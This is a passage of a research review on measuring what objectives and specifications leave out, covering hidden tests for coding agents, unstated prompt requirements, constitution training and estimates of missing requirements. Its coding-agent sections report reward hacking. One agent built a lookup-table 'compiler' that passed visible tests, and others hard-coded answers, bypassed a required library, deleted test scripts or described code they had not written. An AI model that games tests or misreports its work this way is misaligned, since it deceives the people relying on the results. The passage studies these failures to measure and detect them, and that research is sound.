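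If missing penalties are the main cause, model 2 should do much better than model 1 on the reserved penalties, and model 3 should do only slightly better than model 1. If the sum is the main cause, model 3 should recover most of the loss without any penalties. Repeating all four runs with a weaker training judge would show how much judge error adds. The random split makes the reserved penalties comparable to the ones used in training, which the consensus criteria were not.

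## Hidden tests for coding agents

Results from rubrics are hard to interpret partly because a model has to judge every answer. Coding tasks avoid much of this problem because a computer can run a program and check its output. A designer can also leave a requirement out of the tests the agent sees without hiding the requirement itself. The agent reads a full written specification, which might require a database to handle queries combining any of its features. It then revises its program until the program passes the visible tests, and the designer runs hidden tests of behavior that the specification requires.

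The visible tests are the incomplete objective here, and the behavior that only the hidden tests check is the withheld requirement. A program that passes every visible test but fails hidden ones shows that the visible tests are incomplete, but not that the written specification is missing anything. If nobody wrote down that the database must encrypt passwords, neither set of tests will check for it.

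This reasoning assumes that hidden tests never require more than the specification does, which designers need to check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of the benchmark's hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt omits or contradicts. In one task, the prompt's examples start with one space but the hidden tests require two, so an agent fails if it follows the prompt exactly.

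### Single features and combinations

SpecBench, a benchmark released in May 2026, gives agents 30 tasks. They range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, while the hidden tests mostly combine the same features, as a real user would. The benchmark reports

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

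In one program for the SQL database task, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece worked on its own, so the program passed every visible test. But the pieces didn't share information about columns. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped by a column from the joined table, the grouping code couldn't find that column and the query failed. The program passed 35% of the hidden tests, a gap of 65 points.

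The C compiler task produced a more blatant case. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the answers in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

Larger tasks tend to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of results exceed, grows by 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size (28 in the SpecBench abstract). At that rate, it would grow by about 50 points between the JSON parser and the kernel. But code size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

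### A gap can exist before optimization

The gap compares scores on two sets of tests at one moment, so it can be large just because the hidden tests are harder. It is not a withheld-score change or an omission cost. The lookup-table run allows a better comparison, because the same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected the lookup table for its higher visible score. This lowered the hidden score by 43 points but raised the gap by 87 points, from 10 to 97.

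Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a model's bug fixes fail hidden tests before and after the model revises its work to pass its own tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, fixed reported bugs and separately wrote a test for each one. Of the 229 fixes that passed the model's own test immediately, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The model then revised its work on the other bugs, which produced 22 more fixes that passed its own tests. Of these, 14 failed the hidden tests, raising the overall failure rate to 25.5%. The model had already struggled with those 22 bugs, so optimizing on the tests may not be the only reason so many of the fixes failed.

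Honest work often shows a small gap too. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but doesn't work on new data. On tasks scored by accuracy, 69% of the runs that judges considered honest did worse on the new data. The median drop across all honest runs was half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for runs the judges labeled reward hacking. The judges had seen both scores, so this difference partly reflects how they reached their verdicts, but it suggests that designers should look at the size of a gap and not just whether one exists.

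### Stronger agents leave smaller gaps

The leading agents in SpecBench pass nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models pass fewer of the hidden ones. All the agents face the same tests, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates depends on the agent as well as the test suite. A designer who measures this gap with a cheaper, weaker model will probably overestimate the harm that the same suite would allow with a stronger one. Stronger models may make features work together even when no test requires it, much as some models satisfy requirements that their prompts leave out.

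The suite is just as incomplete when a strong agent uses it, but longer optimization may expose more of what is missing. In an earlier experiment by SpecBench's developers, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The gap between their success rates on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100, so designers need results from several checkpoints here too.

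A very weak agent can also have a small gap, because a program that doesn't work fails both sets of tests. On the C compiler task, gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55, and the zeros came from programs that didn't work. Designers should therefore report the hidden score alongside the gap.

### Gaming or inability

SpecBench describes its gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent may also fail a combined test because it can't write the program. The developers classified the programs and found that deliberate exploits, such as the lookup table, were rare. Missed edge cases and features that worked only in isolation were much more common.

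The developers also added combined tests to the visible set. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once the tests required it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were too hard for the agents.

The gap can shrink without the program improving, though, because adding harder tests can lower the visible score. Suppose a program passes all the feature tests and 35% of the combined ones. If combined tests make up half of a new visible set, the same program's visible score falls to 67.5% and the gap shrinks from 65 points to 32.5. The change in the hidden score would better measure what the extra tests achieved.

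In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) varied coding agents' access to the same 222 tests. They asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a web page's data table as a reusable library in a different programming framework, with the working original as the specification. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and in twelve they could run the tests and see which failed, but not read the test code.

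Every prompt required a reusable library, but the tests ran on a demonstration page, so an agent could pass them by writing the behavior into the page and leaving the library unused or incomplete. Ma and colleagues checked for this in the software's selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Agent's model | Tests passed, no access | Tests passed, after using them | Parts bypassing the library, no access | Parts bypassing the library, after using the tests |
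|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 222 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 221–222 | 0 of 12 | 16 of 20 |

The last column leaves out one GPT-5.5 run in which the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. That run scored 161 and bypassed nothing.

Access to the tests raised the average score from 170 to almost 222, so the agents could produce nearly all the behavior they had missed. But they did worse on the requirement for a reusable library, which no test checked. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in two of the finished programs. A GPT-5.5 program still passed all 29 resizing tests, while a Claude program that used its library failed 12 of them.

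This is close to a withholding experiment because it compares how well an unrewarded requirement is met with and without optimization on the tests. But it covers only one task and two agents, and it doesn't settle whether the agents knew they were falling short. Some planned explicitly around what the tests could detect, but some also described a finished library that their code didn't contain.

Even close human supervision doesn't prevent such omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, much as the medical rubrics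 had few criteria about what to avoid.

### Hidden tests and other detectors

Designers who mainly want to catch cheating can also check for edits to the test files or have language models read the finished program. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared these two methods with hidden tests on 154 hard problems from programming contests. They randomly hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and then reviewed the flagged programs by hand.

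Three commercial agents wrote 14 programs that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, such as programs with hard-coded answers. Three used heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case.

Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. On problems with clear requirements, three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed both sets of tests. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, each agent produced one hack that passed all the tests.

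The random split makes hidden and visible tests exchangeable, but if no input in the original suite defeats a heuristic, hiding 30% of the suite won't expose it. SpecBench's hidden tests differ from the visible tests by design, so they can find a broader kind of failure, but this also makes the two scores harder to compare.

The check for edited files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after it had solved the problem. The language models were much better at detecting cheating. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known cheating. But there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating across all the problems, and the reviewers only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged. A designer estimating incompleteness also needs to find honest mistakes, which a cheating detector should ignore.

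### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Another way to measure a specification's completeness is to collect examples of wrong behavior and count how many it rejects. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for formal specifications, which state a program's required behavior as logical statements that software can check.

One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only lists with at least one number, and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The program satisfies it, so an automatic verifier accepts the specification. But the specification would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. To detect such weaknesses, Huang and colleagues run the program, replace its outputs with wrong ones, and calculate

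completeness = wrong input-output pairs rejected / wrong input-output pairs tried.

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The stronger specification also requires the result to be a number from the list. Its completeness is 3/4, compared with 1/4 for the weaker one. Also requiring the function to return −1 for an empty list would raise completeness to 1.

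Huang and colleagues also used completeness as a reward to train models that write specifications. A small model's average completeness was 17.8% before this training, 22.2% after training with the full reward, and 19.1% after training without the completeness reward. Without that reward, completeness therefore rose by 1.3 points (the withheld-score change) and ended 3.1 points lower than with the full reward (the omission cost). When they instead removed the reward for passing the verifier, completeness rose to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that passed the verifier fell below its starting level of 1.7%. Under the full reward, that share was 4.4%. The model had learned to reject more wrong behavior by writing specifications that the verifier couldn't confirm for the program itself.

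This kind of completeness is relative to the program, not to what the designer wants. If the program has a bug, a complete specification will require the bug. The method can therefore find gaps in a specification only where the designer trusts the program's behavior.

Designers can check test suites in a similar way. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures the share of deliberately faulty versions of a program that a suite catches, ignoring any test that the correct program fails. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used faulty versions, along with other methods, to strengthen the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, another widely used benchmark. These checks don't depend on a coding agent's capability, but they don't show how much damage an agent would do by exploiting gaps in the tests.

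Asking a model whether a specification is right is less reliable than testing it. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model reviewing its own formal specifications approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Test results also depend on which faulty programs are used. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) created faulty programs in two ways, with fixed rules and with a language model. In some settings, about 20% of the specifications that caught every fault of one kind missed at least one of the other kind, so a specification with a perfect score may still miss faults that were not tested.

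## Requirements left out of prompts and constitutions

A language model can meet a requirement that its prompt never states, because it has already learned much about what people usually want. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Someone who asks for travel advice without mentioning tone, for example, will probably still get a friendly answer.

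This default behavior complicates the measurement. To measure the effect of omitting a visa reminder, the designer needs scores under three prompts: a bare description of the task, a prompt with every requirement except the visa reminder, and a prompt with all of them. The withheld-score change is the change in score from the first prompt to the second, and the omission cost is the change from the second to the third. A friendly tone might score 99% under all three prompts, so both measurements would be zero for tone, but this would not be evidence about visas.

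Reading a prompt also isn't optimization in the sense of the earlier sections, because nothing rewards the model for meeting the stated requirements at the expense of the unstated ones. Experiments with prompts therefore show how much a description leaves to the model's default behavior, but not how training on an incomplete objective would change that behavior.

### Sixty requirements in rotation

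Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They collected 20 requirements for each task. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and a language model generated the rest by listing possible failures and by analyzing the mistakes of three smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one of them marked it.

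Yang and colleagues used a cyclic design to decide which requirements each prompt would state. They arranged the 20 requirements for a task in a circle in random order, and each prompt stated ten consecutive ones. Moving the starting point one place at a time gave 20 prompts, so each requirement appeared in ten and was missing from the other ten.

Because of this design, every prompt contains exactly one of each pair of requirements on opposite sides of the circle. Whenever the visa reminder is missing, its opposite is present, so the measured difference combines the effect of dropping one with the effect of adding the other. This should mostly cancel out across 60 requirements, but it could distort the result for any single requirement. Reshuffling the circle a few times would fix this.

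Each requirement had its own validator, either a short program or a language model that followed a written checking plan. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with about 95.6% of them. If a requirement didn't apply to a question, the language-model validator counted it as met. A model that never mentions visas would therefore score 80% if only a fifth of the questions involved crossing a border, so the study probably understates the effect of omitting such conditional requirements.

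Across three models from 2024 and early 2025, a requirement's score was 22.6 percentage points lower on average when the prompt didn't state it. The largest drop was 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share varied greatly with the kind of requirement and with where Yang and colleagues found it.

| Requirements | Cases met without being stated, % |
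|---|---|
| All | 41.1 |
| Format | 70.7 |
| Content | 39.9 |
| Style | 32.0 |
| Apply to every input | 53.2 |
| Conditional | 22.9 |
| From existing prompts | 65.2 |
| From brainstorming | 40.0 |
| From analysis of mistakes | 21.5 |

Models often start with a summary without being told to, probably because assistant training encourages it. The figure for format covers only five requirements, though. Conditional requirements are harder to meet by default because they depend on particular circumstances, such as bad weather during a trip.

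The last three rows matter most to a designer choosing what to withhold. Deleting lines from an existing prompt withholds the kind of requirements that models are most likely to satisfy anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list. The figure for requirements found through mistakes is low partly because that search looks for failures. But developers often discover unknown requirements this way too, which is another reason to doubt exchangeability.

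Default behavior can also hide a requirement from the designer. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation:

outputs = log(0.05) / log(1 − share relevant × share violated × share noticed).

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time. A developer who notices every violation needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If a requirement always applies but the model meets it 98% of the time, the developer needs to read 149. A developer who reads only 20 or 30 outputs may never think of the second requirement.

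### When the default changes

Leaving out a requirement that a model meets by default is harmless only while the default lasts. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the prompt didn't state a requirement, the score for meeting it fell by more than 20 points after an update in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write easily skimmable product descriptions. Such changes are another reason to repeat a withholding experiment after each update.

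Changing other lines in the prompt can have a similar effect. An unstated requirement's score had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that of a stated one. When Yang and colleagues excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

The rate also depends on the task, so 41.1% does not apply generally. On health advice and lesson planning, models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements by default.

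Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a reliable remedy for omissions. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. How much omitting a requirement reduces compliance with it therefore depends on how many requirements the full prompt would contain.

Leaving some requirements out of a prompt can improve how well the model meets the full list. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer that chooses which requirements to state, and scored its prompts on all of them, including those left out. For product descriptions, the average score rose from 83.5% to 92.2% while the prompt shrank by about half. The optimizer tended to drop requirements that the model was likely to meet anyway, which left fewer instructions to compete with one another.

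### Information missing from long tasks

Some omissions are impossible to fill by default. If nobody tells an agent what to name an output file, general knowledge of what people want won't supply the name. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed such information from long tasks in office work, software repair and tool use. A language model first divided each task's instructions into small pieces and rated every piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two ratings give

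priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In a payroll task, the name of the output file has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. The name of the attendance file is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5.

These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues deleted the pieces and ran agents on the shortened tasks. They called a deletion outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the outcomes varied, and benign if every attempt succeeded. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. Deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34", for example, leaves a clear request for all users. An agent that finds all users hasn't missed anything it should have inferred, so a designer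 shouldn't count the result as a failure caused by the deletion.

On 100 shortened tool-use tasks, the average success rate of five leading models fell from 96% to 44%. This drop doesn't measure the effect of a typical omission, because Pu and colleagues deliberately selected 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the outcome-critical tasks, 73% of the divergent tasks and 90% of the benign tasks, which averages to 47%. With 20 outcome-critical and 50 benign tasks instead, the same success rates would average 70%. Similarly, an average over withheld requirements depends on how many of them the model could guess.

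The effect of missing information also depends on whether the system can ask questions. When Pu and colleagues let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing information, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 47% to 78%. In the 233 office tasks, replacing information with a vague phrase produced 173 outcome-critical cases, compared with 146 when the information was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "a specific shade of blue" leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas missing information may be easier to notice.

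A designer could use the guessability rating to report scores on withheld requirements separately for those a model could infer and those it couldn't. The designer should rate the requirements before the experiment, since it would be tempting afterwards to label as guessable every requirement the model met without being told.

### Shorter constitutions and different ones

Constitutions contain broader principles, many of which a model may already follow to some extent. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared training on 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution with training on 15 of them. To choose the 15, they recorded which of two answers each principle favored in many conversations. Based on these preferences, they removed redundant principles and kept ones with strong, stable connections to the others.

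They trained two copies of a small Llama 3 model on 11,230 conversations, using principles from the full list for one copy and the short list for the other to decide which of two answers was better. Each principle was used for about 194 conversations on average with the full list and about 749 with the short list. Another Llama model then compared the trained models' answers to 300 new prompts with the original model's answers, once for each of the 58 principles. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

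| Principle missing from the short list | Win rate, trained on 58, % | Win rate, trained on 15, % |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advisory caution | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| Minimal assumptions | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Human rights respect | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Friendly response | 25.7 | 23.3 |

The paper gives win rates for the ten principles with the best results and the ten with the worst. The short list leaves out 11 of these 20. Those 11 have an average win rate of 44.3% with the full list and 44.2% with the short one, so omitting them makes almost no difference on average.

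The 43 missing principles may still have been necessary. The researchers chose the 15 to represent the others, so the short list probably still covered much of what it left out. Including a principle also did little to ensure that the model would follow it. "Ethical sensitivity" is on both lists, but its win rate was 23.3% with the full list and 21.0% with the short one. Omitting a principle makes no difference if training on it doesn't work. Similarly, the win rate for respect for human rights ended 19.3 points below break-even when the short list omitted it, but including it would have prevented only 3.6 points of that decline.

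Developers can also put a constitution in the prompt instead of training the model on it. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models medical-ethics questions under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization guidance on AI for health, and a short safety instruction in the spirit of "first, do no harm". The models graded one another's answers from 0 to 2 on autonomy (respecting patients' choices), avoiding harm, beneficence (actively helping the patient) and justice.

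On clinical dilemmas, beneficence already averaged 1.89 without a constitution, so no text could raise it by more than 0.11. The medical association's principles, which stress patient welfare, raised it by about 0.04. A designer who deleted patient welfare from that text would therefore measure almost no loss from the omission. Justice started at 1.36 and had more room to improve. The World Health Organization's guidance, which stresses equitable access, raised it to 1.53.

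A score near the maximum can still fall, as when the same guidance lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25 and its beneficence score from 1.78 to 1.37. The safety instruction had a milder side effect. It raised the average score for avoiding harm by 0.02 but lowered the average score for autonomy by 0.06, and autonomy fell in eight of the ten models. Emphasizing one principle may therefore weaken another even without training, but the researchers swapped whole documents, so they can't trace a change to a particular line.

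### Training on cases or on reasons

Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution and says the document's content directly shapes Claude's behavior. How broadly it does so depends partly on the training material. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic tried several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in tests where they acted as agents. Training on cases similar to those tests reduced misbehavior on them, but not on separate automated audits.

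The audits served as the withheld requirements, and they caught problems that the test could no longer detect. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Documents about the constitution, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma generalized much further, improving behavior in evaluations that looked very different from the training material. Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough, and that its best methods also taught the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

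A result about a withheld principle may hold only for one way of teaching the others. If training on examples of the other principles doesn't change the model's score on the withheld one, training on explanations of those principles might still raise it.

Withholding a principle also requires removing it from earlier training documents, not just from the fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the spec discussed in those documents.

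### How to test a single principle

Kyrychenko and colleagues removed 43 principles at once, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of any single principle. To measure one principle's effect, researchers would need to train one model on the full constitution and another on the constitution without that principle. Both should start from a model that has had no assistant training, since an assistant may already have learned the principle. Even a pretrained model has probably been trained on published constitutions, so the researchers should also measure its score before training it on either version.

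To withhold a principle from a constitution, researchers would have to remove it from every kind of training material, including documents, example conversations, explanations and the instructions to any judge. Someone who didn't do the editing should search what remains for restatements of the principle. Researchers should replace the deleted material with more on the remaining principles, so that the models trained with and without the withheld principle train for equally long.

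The test questions should be ones where the starting model often violates the principle, and they shouldn't mention the principle. For a principle about respecting a patient's choices, a question about a patient who calmly refuses treatment would be more informative than one about a sore throat. Some principles should also be unusual enough that no model follows them by default. If the score on one of these rises even though the constitution omits it, the other principles must be responsible.

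Testing all 58 principles this way would take 59 models, or 177 training runs if each model is trained with three random seeds. Testing ten principles chosen at random would take 33 runs, which is feasible with small models.

### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly with simple constraints on an answer, such as a word limit or a required keyword. They disagree about how far training on some constraints helps with others.

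Much of the work uses IFEval, a benchmark with 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new kinds. Many leading models of the time scored above 80% on IFEval, but models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. However, they chose the new constraints to be challenging. For example, one requires an answer to contain twice as many statements as questions. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if no developer had trained on IFEval.

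Their own training runs are better evidence and show considerable transfer. They trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6.

They also retrained the model with entire categories of constraint left out. Omitting limits on length or rules about keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting rules about capital letters or format barely affected it. The model apparently learned or already had enough skill to follow the missing rules on capital letters and format, but not those on length and keywords. Transfer was incomplete even within a single kind of constraint. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on such mismatched ranges consistently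 gave lower scores than training on the test ranges.

Two other studies report transfer. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained on five types of constraint and found gains on most of the other types in IFEval. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) presents its results as evidence against overfitting, but the gains on IFBench were only 1.3 to 2.5 points for four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For the largest of the four, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers lowered the score by 3.1 points.

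These findings are compatible because training can help with unseen constraints while helping more with familiar ones. The benefit for unseen constraints seems to depend on how closely they are related to the familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues designed their 29 training constraints to teach basic skills such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests. That may be why their gain was so much larger.

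### Why transfer can't clear unknown requirements

In all these tests, the prompt states a constraint that the model never saw in training, such as a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. The experiments therefore measure whether a model can follow a new instruction. An unknown requirement never appears in the prompt, so being good at following instructions doesn't directly help the model meet it.

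Pyatkin and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to measure the general quality of answers to ordinary requests, which is closer to an unstated requirement. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the same training that improved its IFBench score by 19.1 points. In one extreme case, the model had to find the most profitable price for potted flowers and include certain keywords in its answer. It repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. A designer who withheld only new formatting constraints, and stated them at test time, would have concluded that this training was safe.

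Adding a reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but IFBench then reached only 30. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, saw AlpacaEval rise from 7.9 to 22.0 when they trained an earlier version of Tülu 3. Most of their training constraints were about things like style and content, which a language model had to judge. The starting point probably matters too, since the withheld score rose for the weaker starting model and fell for the stronger one, and the two trained models ended within a point of each other.

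Transfer is also likely to be strongest for the requirements a designer can withhold most easily. Other people have probably written down any requirement common enough to come to mind, so the model may have been trained on some version of it. It may also require the same skill as the trained requirements. An unknown requirement may have neither advantage, particularly if it rarely applies.

The loss from leaving out unknown requirements could depend heavily on how often models meet them by default. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that models handled 41.1% of cases by default and that the average drop was 22.6 points. If the cases handled by default lost nothing, the other 58.9% lost about 38 points on average. Suppose unknown requirements also lose about 38 points when models don't meet them by default. The average loss would then be about 13 points if models meet them as often as the requirements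 from existing prompts, and about 30 if models meet them only as often as the requirements that came from analyzing mistakes.

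## Estimating how many requirements are missing

A designer with a good estimate of the average loss from an omission still has to estimate how many omissions there are. To do this, the designer can withhold known requirements in a second way, by hiding them from the people or models who write the specification and counting how many they rediscover. The share they miss suggests what share of the other requirements they missed too. This method doesn't require training a model.

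### Hiding what the designer already knows

In an invented example, a designer knows 20 requirements for a medical rubric and shows none of them to a group of reviewers, who write their own list from a description of the task. The reviewers come up with 15 of the hidden 20, plus 30 other requirements that the designer accepts as valid. If they were equally likely to think of any requirement, hidden or not, they should have found about the same share of both groups:

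15 / 20 = 30 / total number of others.

The estimated total is therefore 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, which leaves 10 requirements that neither the designer nor the reviewers have thought of.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this method to Mills, who proposed it for software in 1972. Engineers add artificial bugs to a program, then use the share of them that testers find to estimate what share of the real bugs the testers have found.

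Twenty hidden requirements give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 15 of them, the result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 53% to 89%, which would leave between 4 and 26 requirements missing. Hiding more would narrow the range, but reviewers would spend more time rediscovering things the designer already knows. In *Estimating the Number of Faults*, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) calculated when adding artificial faults, the equivalent of hidden requirements, is worthwhile in software testing. They assumed that all faults are equally easy to find and that every detection takes the same effort. Adding artificial faults helped greatly when testers found few of the faults, but not when they found about two thirds or more.

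The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the hidden requirements are as hard to find as the others. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's objection that artificial bugs are much easier to find than real ones. Hidden requirements are probably easier to find too, because somebody has already thought of them. If the reviewers found 75% of the hidden requirements but only half of the others, there would be 60 others, and 30 would still be missing instead of the estimated 10.

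Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) effectively ran this test on language models in *RubricBench*. Experts wrote a short rubric from each task's instructions, and five automated methods then wrote their own without seeing the experts'. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The best method started from general criteria that people had written, so it had some human help in reaching 54%.

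Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no expert criterion, and Zhang and colleagues treat these as irrelevant. The estimate of missing requirements depends heavily on whether that is right. One method generated 13.2 criteria per task, about 10 of them unmatched, and recovered 40.4% of the experts' criteria. If all 10 were valid, Mills's formula would give about 25 requirements per task beyond the experts' criteria, with 15 still missing. If only 2 were valid, it would give 5, with 3 missing. The designer therefore has to decide which unmatched criteria are valid before estimating how many requirements are missing.

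### Comparing independent lists

A designer can also compare lists from reviewers who worked separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 valid requirements, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists (again, the numbers are invented). The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 24, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all requirements, then 20 is half the total, and the total is

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

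Together the reviewers found 32, so 8 are missing. Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and use the share of marked animals in a second catch to estimate the population. For two reviewers, the number missing simplifies to

missing = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both,

which here is 12 × 8 / 12 = 8.

The reviewers have to work independently. If the second had seen the first's list and repeated 18 of its items, the estimated number of missing requirements would be less than one. If one reviewer were a doctor looking for medical errors and the other an editor looking for bad writing, they might share only 4 items, and the estimate would rise to 80.

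With more reviewers, the designer can use a lower bound known as Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao. It needs only the number of requirements that exactly one reviewer found and the number that exactly two found:

missing ≥ (found once)² / (2 × found twice).

If several reviewers find 45 requirements in total, 12 of them once and 9 twice, at least 144 / 18 = 8 are missing.

To derive the bound, suppose reviewers find a given requirement λ times on average, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. The expected number of requirements they never find is the sum of e^−λ over all requirements. The expected number found once is the sum of λe^−λ, and the expected number found twice is half the sum of λ²e^−λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of λe^−λ can't exceed the product of the sums of e^−λ and λ²e^−λ. Rearranging gives the bound. The two sides are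 equal only if every requirement is equally easy to find, so when some are harder, the formula underestimates on average how many are missing. The bound holds for expected numbers, so an unlucky sample can still give too high an estimate.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used this method on prompts. They counted short instructions that reliably improved a model's performance on a task, drawn from online sources, a language model's suggestions and prompts that an optimizer had already improved. Their version of the formula,

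missing = found once × (found once − 1) / (2 × (found twice + 1)),

also works when nothing appears exactly twice. In the example above it gives 6.6. They stress that the estimate covers only what their own sources would eventually produce, and not what no source could find. A change to a prompt's tone, for instance, falls outside the count because they can't break it into separate instructions.

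### Results from software inspections

Software engineers have tested such estimates on documents with a known number of defects. Briand and colleagues used data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where professionals had each read a requirements document alone and listed its defects. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, had 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known total.

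| What the estimate allows for | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors are better than others | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are harder to find than others | −52% | −28% |

The method in the middle row makes the same assumptions as the two-reviewer formula. Chao's estimates had smaller typical errors but were occasionally far too high, especially with few inspectors. Briand and colleagues conclude that no method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, they recommend the jackknife, shown in the last row, although its results still varied a lot between teams.

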